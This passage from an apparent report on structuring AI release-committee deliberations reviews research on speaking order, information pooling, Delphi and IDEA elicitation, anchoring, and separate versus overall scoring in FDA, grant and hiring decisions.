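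Earlier experiments had suggested that first speakers have a lot of influence. In a 1987 study described in the preprint, the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the members' earlier private opinions did. But the first proposers had chosen to go first, and people who do that may be more assertive throughout. In 1992, Suzanne Weisband compared self-selected first proposers with randomly chosen ones and found that the random ones had much less influence. Her groups knew when the first proposer had been chosen at random, so they may have discounted what that person said. Still, some of the apparent effect of speaking first is probably due to the kind of person who chooses to do it.

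### When the FDA stopped voting in turn

FDA advisory committees provide evidence from experts with much more at stake, since they advise on whether a drug or medical device is safe and effective. As the first section reported, they stopped voting aloud in turn in 2007, and unanimous votes then became much less common. *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2015) reports that members began voting by raising their hands in August 2007 and switched to electronic voting a few months later. The votes remained public, but members could no longer see how others voted before voting themselves.

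Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how often members copied one another. In their statistical model, some members vote only on their own assessment, while others also take account of earlier votes. They estimate that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that members did so in only 9% of the votes cast in turn.

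The two figures are compatible, because a member who is willing to follow will often agree with the earlier votes anyway. In the worked example above, where everyone is willing to follow, 14% of votes in a committee of five and 28% in a committee of fifteen go against the voter's own view. The FDA estimate is lower than both, but it is still enough to matter, because one or two copied votes can turn a divided committee into a unanimous one.

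Copying may explain less of the change than this suggests, since *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* attributes most of it to broader discussion. The researchers studied transcripts of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. Under simultaneous voting, members covered a wider range of topics, shared the talking time more equally and put more of their questions to each other. The researchers argue that members who can no longer wait to hear other people's votes have to find out what they think beforehand. Once the researchers accounted for the range of topics, the effect of the voting method on unanimity fell by more than half and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

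If they are right, an estimate that attributes the change to copied votes will be too high. But nobody randomly assigned meetings to have broader discussions, and harder cases may produce both more topics and more disagreement. We therefore can't tell from the transcripts how much each mechanism contributed.

The same researchers found signs that advice improved. After the reform, a smaller share of the drugs that committees recommended later left the market or received the FDA's boxed warning for serious risks. This is the only evidence here on whether decisions got better rather than just less unanimous. But it compares two periods, and problems with drugs from the earlier period have had longer to emerge. Other things were also changing at the time. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) places the reform in the context of a controversy over members'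 conflicts of interest.

Urfalino and Costa argue that observers have underestimated what the old method of voting aloud contributed, because it let members express themselves in a way that a show of hands or a button does not. The reform therefore changed both what members knew when they voted and how they could explain themselves, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two changes.

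Speaking order may have mattered separately. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of the FDA's panel on circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005 in which at least one member dissented. Seating determined when members spoke, and those who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, even at meetings where the panel voted simultaneously. A simple cascade would produce the opposite pattern, because later members would follow earlier ones. Perhaps the early speakers had persuaded most of the panel before the last ones spoke, or perhaps the seating plan happened to place members with unusual views at the end.

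### Polling order in juries

Juries seem well suited to studying voting order, but researchers rarely get to observe real ones, so experimenters have mostly used mock juries. Devine writes in *Jury Decision Making* that the taping of several federal juries in 1955 caused intense protest.

Suppose a six-person jury takes a straw poll when three members lean towards guilty and three towards not guilty. If everyone on one side votes first, the fourth juror may abandon her view because the three votes against it suggest a majority that does not exist. If the two sides had alternated, she would have heard two votes against her view and one for it.

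An experiment with mock jurors could isolate the effect of voting order better than the FDA data allow, by recording each person's view beforehand and controlling who votes when. But order should matter most when a group is evenly split, and mock jurors have no expertise to defend and send no one to prison. Such an experiment would therefore be a poor guide to how often a run of votes sways specialists.

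### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably what people had done before the discussion. At ICML, every reviewer had written a review and could read the others' before the discussion began, so the opener's message added little to what they already knew. Written scores may also be hard to abandon. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) mentions frequent complaints that reviewers don't revise their scores enough after authors reply. FDA members could arrive with firm opinions, but they had not submitted scores that the others could see.

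People who write down a score first can still change it. Rastogi and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers saw made-up scores from fictitious colleagues and changed their own 47% of the time. The ICML reviewers also converged, but they did not give extra weight to whoever went first.

Status and visibility differed too. ICML reviewers did not know each other's names and typed their comments over several days. Members of an FDA committee sat in one room, knew each other's reputations and voted on the public record. Public votes give people a reason to follow others to gain approval, as well as to make use of what others know. The importance of the decision might encourage members to think for themselves, or it might make them more afraid of being the only one to get it wrong.

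The committee described earlier, where people speak in turn without having scored anything, most resembles an FDA committee before 2007. Its members know each other, discuss a technical case aloud and hear each other's verdicts before giving their own. Its position is worse in one respect, because the engineer may depend on the head of research for his next promotion, whereas FDA advisers do not work for the company whose drug they are judging. A committee that collected written scores first would be more like ICML, especially if it circulated them without names.

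The ICML trial cannot show that written reviews protect against the first-speaker effect, because it had no group of reviewers who entered the discussion without writing one. The reviewers' anonymity or the slow, typed format may have protected them more. None of these studies looked at employees deciding whether to release their own company's product, or tested a first speaker with power over the listeners' careers. It is unknown how far such a person would sway a release committee, or whether separate scoring would be enough to prevent it.

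## How should private judgement and discussion be combined?

Meeting lets committee members share what they each know, which their scores alone don't show. A committee worried about first speakers swaying the others could average its members' private scores instead of meeting, but it would lose this exchange.

Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a safety case supports release. All three know two reassuring facts: the model failed test A and it failed test B. Each also knows one worrying fact that the others have missed. The first knows that half the runs of test B crashed, the second that the testers gave the model only one attempt at test A, and the third that an outside tester got much further with better tools. Each reviewer weighs two reassuring facts against one worrying fact and votes for release, even though together they know three worrying facts and only two reassuring ones.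 Giving more weight to confident votes wouldn't help, because all three lean the same wrong way. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* explains this with a similar example about a criminal suspect.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, meaning that the facts favour one option but no member can see that alone. Only discussion can reveal the favoured option, and it often fails to do so.

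### Why groups miss what their members know

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had students in groups of four choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. In 18 groups, every member read all the information, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read only two of A's good points, though the four members together had all eight, and 18% of these groups chose A.

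Discussion tended to strengthen members' first impressions. In one version of the split condition, 61% of students preferred candidate B before discussion and 75% preferred him afterwards. They also remembered more of the winner's good points after discussion, although most of them had already read those points.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by sampling. The more people know a fact, the more likely someone is to mention it. If each of the three safety reviewers has a 40% chance of raising any fact she knows, a fact that all three know has about a 78% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6³). A fact that only one of them knows has a 40% chance, so the chance that all three worrying facts come up is about 6% (0.4³). People also tend to raise points that support the option they already favour, which makes the worrying facts even less likely to come up.

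Later studies have mostly found the same thing. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in 2012 and, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different information than when they all held the same. Larger groups have typically talked for longer but spent a larger share of the discussion on what everyone knew, so adding members doesn't solve the problem. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everyone knew, but only how much they discussed the other facts affected how well they chose.

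Unlike these students, safety reviewers all receive the same document. But a safety case can be long, and each reviewer will notice the faults she was trained to look for, so the effect is probably similar. The experimenters also arranged the facts so that first impressions would be wrong. If most safety cases are about as good or bad as they look, a committee will encounter few hidden profiles, and discussion will usually change little.

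### Four procedures

The four procedures below are meant to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting the influence of other people's opinions. Each begins with private work and ends with a private second judgement.

**Delphi** participants never meet. Each answers a questionnaire alone, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and comments, and they answer again. This may repeat for several rounds, and the group's result is the mean or median of the final answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces every human participant with a language model.

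**The nominal group technique** brings people into one room but has them work silently and alone at first, which is why the group is called "nominal". Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq developed it in the early 1970s, originally for gathering ideas. In the original version, members write down ideas alone, then read them out one at a time until the list is complete. They then discuss the list and vote on or rank the ideas in private.

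**Estimate-talk-estimate** applies the same pattern to numbers. Members write an estimate, discuss the question freely and write a second estimate. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) treats the term as another name for the nominal group technique. The two would be nearly identical for a committee that scores a safety case.

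*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps of IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. For each question, a participant privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and her confidence that the truth lies within the range. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates without names and leads a discussion to clarify what the question means and test the evidence. Participants don't have to agree. Each makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

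| | Private at first | Shared before the second judgement | Who is anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Estimates and comments | Written summary of both | Everyone, throughout |
| Nominal group technique | Ideas or estimates | Ideas or estimates, then open discussion | Nobody in the discussion, but the final vote is private |
| Estimate-talk-estimate | Estimates | Whatever members choose to say | Nobody in the discussion, but the second estimate is private |
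| IDEA | Best guess, range and confidence | All estimates, then a guided discussion | Whoever made each estimate, though not always whoever speaks |

The ranges in IDEA are meant to limit overconfidence, and the facilitator has to make them comparable before showing them. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of serious misuse at 10%, gives a range of 6% to 18% and is 60% sure of that range. To convert it to an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60, which gives 4.7% to 20.7%. The reviewer can change the new range in the second round if it looks wrong to her.

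IDEA lets people discuss openly while their scores stay anonymous. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, 33 participants discussed military and other security uses of AI, but their scores were anonymous in both rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies IDEA to AI risks and focuses the discussion on the questions where the first estimates differ most. Experts do not have to change their estimates after the discussion.

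Combining private judgement with discussion takes time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single ransomware scenario had ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert faced making 50 sets of estimates and giving reasons for them. The researchers therefore left out factors that were already at least 85% likely without AI. Hemming and colleagues took five weeks to run their study by email, and 18 of their 76 participants dropped out between rounds.

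### Are the results more accurate?

In the most direct comparison, structured methods did little better than an ordinary meeting. Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, which estimated the answers to ten factual questions using one of four methods: free discussion, the nominal group technique, Delphi or a prediction market, in which people trade bets on the answer. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi beat free discussion on two questions and equalled it on the other eight, while prediction markets did worse than free discussion on three questions and no better on the rest. Delphi was also more accurate than the average of the members' first private estimates, but the nominal group technique improved little on that average.

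Before the trial, eight experts predicted how the methods would rank, and none expected free discussion to beat any other method. But the researchers deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, and the students had no bosses in their groups. Structure should help most when members know different facts or fear a senior colleague. Both are true of a release committee, so this trial probably understates how much structure could help one.

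Older trials slightly favour structured methods. A 1999 review by Rowe and Wright counted five studies in which Delphi was more accurate than unstructured interaction and one in which it was less accurate. Graefe and Armstrong excluded two papers that did not measure the accuracy of numerical judgements, which left three studies in favour of Delphi, one against and two ties. Gustafson and colleagues found in 1973 that estimate-talk-estimate beat both free discussion and Delphi, but Fischer found no differences in 1981.

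Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on people who knew the subject. The participants predicted measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as wind speed, water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish, and the researchers later checked 13 of the predictions against the data. The median individual scored 0.042 in the first round on the study's error scale, where lower is better. The groups' averages scored about 0.031 in the first round and 0.027 in the second. Averaging private estimates therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement, and the rest came from everything that happened between the rounds.

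Of the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall, but when a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time, which is hard to tell from chance. The groups' 80% ranges improved more clearly, containing the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second.

The study had no control group that made a second estimate without feedback or discussion, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. But participants also caught errors during the discussion that they might have missed on a second look, and a single large error can badly distort a small panel's average. One participant had put the starfish density at 60, but wrote during the discussion that this was a mistake and, after analysing the data, cut it to 0.6 (the true value was 0.14).

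The average judgement of all 58 people who completed both rounds was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine. Neither experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted who would do well, so a release committee may gain more from having a few reviewers score separately than from searching for the best one.

### Agreement within a panel and between panels

Studies of research funding suggest that discussion can bring committee members' scores closer together without making them more reliable, although members often take close scores as a sign that the discussion went well. In 2017, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health score the same grant applications. Discussion brought scores closer together within each panel but moved them further apart between panels. Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues compared two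 panels that assessed the same medical research proposals in Finland, and concluded in 2012 that discussion did not make the reviews more reliable.

If each panel settles on its own standard, an application's score depends more on which panel read it. A funder can detect this by sending the same applications to several panels, but an AI company with one release committee can't make that comparison, and the committee's members will see their growing agreement as progress.

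Experiments on social influence help explain when convergence improves a group's answer. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students to estimate numerical facts several times and showed some of them the others' estimates between rounds. Those students' estimates converged and their confidence rose, but their collective answer did not become more accurate. In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported that the average moved towards the truth in networks where everyone had equal influence, because people whose first estimates were better tended to revise them less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, which helped only if that estimate was good.

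The difference is easy to see with five reviewers who score a test whose right score, as later experience shows, was 4.

| What the reviewers do | Scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 3, 4, 5, 8, 10 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| All move halfway to the average | 4.5, 5, 5.5, 7, 8 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Only the two least accurate move halfway to the average | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
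| All move halfway to the person who said 10 | 6.5, 7, 7.5, 9, 10 | 8.0 | 1.3 |

The second row resembles what Lorenz and colleagues found, and the last two rows resemble the two kinds of network. In the second and fourth rows the scores are equally close together, but the average is wrong by 2 points in one and 4 in the other. A chair who looks only at how far the scores have converged can't tell these two rows apart.

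In both of these experiments, people saw only each other's numbers. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues let people talk in an experiment they published in 2018. A large crowd at a public event answered general knowledge questions privately, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. Averaging the answers of just a few groups gave a better estimate than averaging the whole crowd's private first answers. Much of the gain may have come from people exchanging reasons. But the best result came from averaging several groups that had not heard each other, which a single committee cannot do.

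### Two groups of cybersecurity experts

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) happened to reproduce the grant-panel result on a small scale. The study used IDEA to ask experts how much a language model would help a gang of cybercriminals that had already got into a large company's systems. The experts were told that the gang had a 25% chance of creating working malware without a model. They then looked at five hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team had needed, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each exercise, they estimated the gang's chance of success if that exercise was the hardest the model could solve.

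The workshop lasted two hours and took place online. The organisers split the experts into two groups and put colleagues from the same organisation in different ones. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to write down an estimate and a reason, five minutes to read and discuss their own group's estimates, and two and a half minutes to revise. Seven experts finished. The researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question, which left three in group A and two in group B for the harder exercises. These are their estimates for the two hardest:

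| Fastest human time | Group A, first | Group A, second | Group B, first | Group B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 65%, 70%, 75% | 70%, 70%, 75% | 37%, 38% | 38%, 38% |

On the four-hour exercise, discussion cut the spread within group A from 20 percentage points to 5, and within group B from 3 to 0. But the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. It also grew slightly on the hardest exercise, although it narrowed on the three easier ones.

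The groups disagreed about what the exercises showed. Group A thought many gangs lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles and that real malware development is much messier. Group B's argument is an undercutting defeater, meaning an objection to the inference from the test result to real use rather than to the result itself. A committee made up only of group B would have recorded 38% with near-perfect agreement, and its minutes would not have shown that another group of experts rejected its reasoning.

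Combining the groups' estimates doesn't resolve this. The average of the five final estimates for the hardest exercise is 58%, which is at least 12 points away from every expert's own estimate. The median is 70%, but only because three of the five experts were in group A.

The first estimates were also less independent than they look. The experts discussed each exercise before starting the next, and one member of group B wrote that the earlier discussion had changed their approach to judging the hardest one. From then on, this expert considered whether an exercise resembled a real network and paid less attention to its difficulty. A safety committee can avoid this problem if its members score every dimension before discussing any of them.

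A study with five usable experts is weak evidence about the true risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger Delphi study, with 272 experts and three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons given, without names. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if governments and companies took no new measures. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

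The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval measures how precisely the study estimated the average, not how closely the experts agreed, and it shrinks as more people answer. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so the interval implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of somewhere between 14 and 31 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the chance of extreme outcomes, and they think the Delphi method exposes this disagreement but does not resolve it.

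### When a first score becomes an anchor

All these procedures ask people for a private judgement before they have heard the others, and people may then cling to it. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt tested this in 2003 with people working individually, so nobody could withhold facts or put pressure on them. They gave people partial information that favoured the wrong option, asked for a preference, and then supplied everything that a perfect discussion would have brought out. Many people still stuck with their first choice, partly because they gave more weight to information that supported it.

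Hemming and colleagues concluded that the experts in their study similarly anchored strongly on their own first estimates. In the second round, the typical participant changed only three of their 13 best guesses. How much people changed their estimates on the reef questions had no relationship with how accurate their first estimates were. Anchoring would be harmless if the people who held firm were the ones who had been right, as in the networks that Becker and colleagues studied.

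The students in the presidential election experiment had also written down a private preference before they talked, but their groups still tended to choose the candidate who started with the most support. This happened in 43 of the 47 groups where one candidate had more initial supporters than any other. Private scoring preserves minority views until the meeting, but it doesn't ensure that the majority will consider them.

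The objection is weaker than it appears. People form a preference as they read, whether or not they write it down, and none of these studies compared people who recorded a first judgement with people who formed one without recording it. Anchors people set for themselves also distort a group's judgement less than a shared one, because they differ from person to person and averaging partly cancels them out.

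*Announcing* the first scores is a separate step, and there is better evidence against it. In 2010, Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who had learned the others' preferences paid less attention to the evidence they received afterwards. The experiment with 180 students and job candidates, described in the first section, comes from the same research. The 2010 finding is awkward for Delphi and IDEA, because both show everyone the first estimates before participants have finished exchanging arguments.

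### Sharing reasons before verdicts

A committee could keep the private scores but delay announcing them. Each reviewer would score every dimension alone and write down her reasons. The committee's secretary would then circulate the reasons without the scores, starting with those that only one reviewer had raised, since a normal discussion is most likely to miss these. After discussing the reasons, the reviewers would score again in private, and nobody would see the scores until this second round was finished.

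If each reviewer in the example at the start of this section had written down her worrying fact, all three would be on the list before anyone knew that the vote was unanimous, and the chance of their coming up would no longer be 6%. Experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt and by Winquist and Larson support this approach, but they tested it only indirectly and on students. Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, recommend a similar combination for academic journals, with private scores, written reasons, discussion and no pressure to agree. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether it would improve peer review as it has improved judgements elsewhere.

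Reviewers' written reasons can reveal their scores. A reviewer who writes that half the runs of test B crashed has plainly not given it a 9, and on a small panel her colleagues may guess who wrote it. Hiding the scores also has a drawback, because an odd number is sometimes the only sign that someone has made a slip or misunderstood the question. The estimate of 60 starfish might have gone into the average if nobody had looked at it. The secretary can deal with this by reading the scores and asking the reviewers with the highest and lowest how they understood the question, without telling the rest of the panel what they scored. The IDEA facilitator on the reef study similarly asked for the reasoning at both extremes, although the estimates were already on display.

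It is harder to control how reviewers use each other's reasons once they have them. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* that a group has to get right how intensively it deals with information and how biased it is in doing so, both when members discuss facts and when they process them. Circulating reasons first should make the discussion less biased, but a reviewer could still dismiss a colleague's defeater because it conflicts with her own first score. The committee could ask each reviewer to state, next to her second score, which of the others' points changed her mind and why she rejected the rest. It could also put off any overall verdict until it has discussed every dimension, as in the Mediating Assessments Protocol.

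Sharing reasons also does not protect a panel from a persuasive mistake. The two cybersecurity groups diverged because each found its own argument convincing, and hiding their numbers would probably have made little difference. A company with six reviewers could divide them into two panels of three that discuss the case separately and meet only after both have scored it again. Each panel would have fewer facts to pool, and its average would be noisier. But if one panel ended near 38% and the other near 70%, the company would know before the release decision that its reviewers disagreed about what the tests meant.

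## Is scoring separate dimensions better than giving one overall verdict?

A reviewer who hasn't heard her colleagues' views or seen the developer's rating can still be swayed by her own first impression. If the opening chapter of a safety case impresses her, she may read the later ones less critically. Scoring the dimensions one at a time should limit this. Studies of hiring and scientific review mostly favour separate scores over an overall verdict, though in some, separate scores made little difference. How the committee combines the scores also matters, because an average that works well for job candidates can hide a fatal gap in a safety case.

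### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

In 1956, Daniel Kahneman redesigned the interviews that the Israeli army used to assess recruits. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. Interviewers also gave an intuitive rating after scoring the traits. This rating was useful too, and combining it with the average gave the best prediction.

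Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony tell this story in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, where they extend the method to business decisions. They call the separate scores "mediating assessments" because they come between the evidence and the verdict. If a company is deciding whether to buy a competitor, their Mediating Assessments Protocol has five steps:

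1. Before the analysis begins, the decision-makers choose a handful of assessments, such as the likely savings, the hidden liabilities and the quality of the other company's managers.
2. Analysts write a chapter on each topic and rate it using only the facts in that chapter. The rating expresses how strongly those facts favour or oppose the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is.
3. The analysts keep the ratings separate, so that neither a colleague's opinion nor a good result on one topic affects the rating of another.
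4. The board discusses one topic at a time. Members consider each proposed rating individually and then as a group, and accept or change it.
5. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until the board has settled every rating and can see them all together. The members then discuss the deal and vote.

The board stops early only if it finds a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, adds that ratings should compare the case with similar ones where possible. A venture capital firm that adopted the method matches each new founder to the most similar founders it already knows, because colleagues had understood words like "strong" differently. A safety reviewer could similarly ask whether the testing was more thorough than in the company's last five safety cases.

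The fourth step has a weakness for a release committee because board members start from the analysts' proposed rating, which may anchor their judgment. An AI developer's own staff would probably write the chapters, so reviewers should score each dimension before they see the proposed rating.

No published study appears to have tested the whole protocol against an ordinary meeting. Members of the venture capital firm reported that the protocol saved time and led to several better investments, but they had no comparison group. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote that the quantitative effects would take years to assess. The argument for the protocol therefore depends on evidence about its parts.

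### The halo effect

The protocol uses separate ratings partly to guard against the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of one quality spreads to judgements of others. Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character matched too closely to be separate judgements. In the venture capital firm, an impressive product demonstration could lead the partners to rate the managers more highly.

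Grant reviewers' scores fit this pattern. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had reviewers score each application on five criteria: significance, innovation, approach, investigators and environment. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analysed 123,707 applications and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.75 between the criteria. A halo could produce such correlations, but so could real differences in quality, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations. Good scientists at well-equipped universities probably write better research plans.

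A halo effect makes a set of scores look more informative than it is. If a reviewer gives a safety case 8, 8, 7 and 8 because she liked the first chapter, all four scores reflect that one impression. Having a different person score each chapter would prevent this, but reviewers need to see how the argument's claims fit together. The committee could instead have each reviewer read the chapters in a different order, so that their first impressions don't all come from the same chapter.

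### Evidence from hiring

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores the answers on fixed scales. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms a general impression. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports revised estimates, first published in 2022, that put the average correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

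Estimates from 1998 were higher, at 0.51 and 0.38. Companies mostly hire people who interview well, which narrows the range of scores and weakens the correlation, so researchers adjust for this. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers adjusted too much, because they applied corrections from studies of job applicants to studies of existing employees. The gap between the two kinds of interview is wider in the new estimates.

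Results also varied a lot between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.19 for structured interviews and 0.16 for unstructured ones. If both sets of results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen structured interview would predict worse than a randomly chosen unstructured one about 18% of the time.

Interview research doesn't isolate the effect of separate scoring, because structured interviewers also ask better and more consistent questions. Reviewers of a safety case already have some of that consistency, since they all read the same document.

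Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, looked only at how people combine information once they have it. In 2013 they pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which a formula and human judges predicted the same outcome. The judges had at least as much information as the formula, and often more. These are the average correlations with what later happened:

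| Outcome | Formula | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The two methods are almost tied in the last row, though the figure for human judgement there comes from only 161 students. The formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest statistical adjustment. In one 1964 study of 38 students, lecturers did better than the formula (correlations of 0.74 and 0.54), although chance could explain a difference that size in such a small group.

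People predict less accurately than formulas mainly because they are inconsistent. A judge may weigh past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next, usually without good reason. Kuncel and colleagues report that a formula built from a judge's own past ratings usually predicts better than the judge does.

This evidence supports scoring the dimensions separately but counts against the last step of the Mediating Assessments Protocol, in which the board reaches an overall judgement without a formula. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because the criteria may interact. In the army interviews, the average score and the delayed intuitive rating together gave the best predictions, which suggests a compromise. A release committee could calculate a result from its scores and require a written reason for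 departing from it.

### Evidence from scientific review

Separate ratings have also increased agreement among people who judge scientific work. In the 1990s an NIH subcommittee recommended that grant reviewers rate three criteria and give no overall rating. If NIH needed a single number, the subcommittee wanted staff to calculate it by formula, preferably as a simple average. NIH declined, saying that nobody had compared the two methods using scientific material.

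Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, asked people at scientific conventions to give each talk either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. Separate ratings produced more agreement among raters in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In a second experiment, with posters, separate ratings also produced more agreement, but the difference was not significant.

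Greater agreement does not prove greater accuracy, since nobody knew which talks were best. Some of the gain in agreement may also come from averaging, because an average of five ratings usually varies less than a single rating.

The advantage can also shrink as the number of options grows. Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, had people rate colleges and also compare them in pairs. Separate ratings matched the paired choices better than overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. Participants in all three of their experiments preferred giving overall ratings. The researchers suspected that overall ratings make it easier for people to use a tempting but illegitimate criterion, and an experiment with job applicants gave this some support. The launch date might be such a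 criterion for a release committee.

Separate scores did not remove a racial gap in NIH grant reviews. NIH introduced its five criterion scores in 2009, and psychologists had reason to hope that scoring fixed criteria would reduce social bias. *NIH peer review* (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020) matched 890 applications from Black scientists with 1,676 similar ones from white scientists, all from 2014 to 2016. Black applicants received worse overall scores, and the criterion scores fully accounted for the difference. If bias caused the gap, it had already affected the criterion scores. The study could not establish how much of the gap came from bias rather than from differences between the applications.

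Education researchers disagree about separate scoring too. Royce Sadler argues that assessing complex work against criteria set in advance has weak theoretical support and often leads to unsound judgements. *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?* (Sievers, 2023) notes that researchers have not settled whether separate or overall marking is more reliable.

Measured agreement between reviewers also depends on which work they see. A mock NIH review of top-quality proposals found no agreement, but *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) cautions that looking only at the best proposals can produce this result. When proposals are nearly equal in quality, most of the variation in scores comes from the reviewers. A release committee may face the same problem if it sees only the safety cases that the company expects to pass.

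### What NIH changed in 2025

NIH reorganised its five review criteria into three factors for most research grants with deadlines from 25 January 2025. The *Simplified Peer Review Framework* combines significance and innovation into "importance of the research", which reviewers score from 1 (best) to 9. They score "rigor and feasibility" on the same scale. For "expertise and resources", which covers the investigators and their environment, they say whether these are adequate and describe any gaps, without scoring them.

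NIH (2023) said it simplified its review mainly because scientists had complained that the process was too complex and distracted reviewers from scientific merit, and that an applicant's reputation had too much influence. The University of Kentucky's *NIH Simplified Review Framework* describes reputational bias as "giving big names a pass and unknowns extra scrutiny", which is a halo effect. With a yes-or-no answer, reviewers cannot give a famous laboratory an especially good score.

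In its new instructions, NIH (2025) also forbids reviewers to average the two factor scores. Importance sets a limit on the overall score, and the other factors can confirm that score or make it worse, because excellent methods can't make an unimportant question important. NIH had previously let reviewers weigh the criteria as they saw fit.

Reviewers weighed the criteria differently after NIH changed its review categories and instructions. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Jacobson, 2026) compares about 31,000 reviews from just before the change with a similar number from the first round after it. Before the change, the approach score had a standardised weight of 0.65 in the overall score, compared with 0.25 for significance and 0.09 for innovation. Afterwards, the weights were 0.56 for rigor and feasibility and 0.46 for importance. Because NIH changed the categories and instructions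 together, the figures can't separate their effects. They also don't show that NIH now funds better research.

The score for the investigators had a weight of only 0.05 even before the change. If reputation swayed reviewers, it probably did so mostly through the scores they gave the research itself, and replacing the investigator score with a yes-or-no answer wouldn't necessarily stop that.

NIH meetings also reverse the protocol's order. Under NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, issued in January 2026, assigned reviewers announce their overall scores before explaining their views on each factor. However, an August 2026 proposal would give the separate scores more prominence. According to the *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, NIH would stop releasing exact overall scores and report only a broad category alongside the factor scores.

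### Why separate reviewers still share errors

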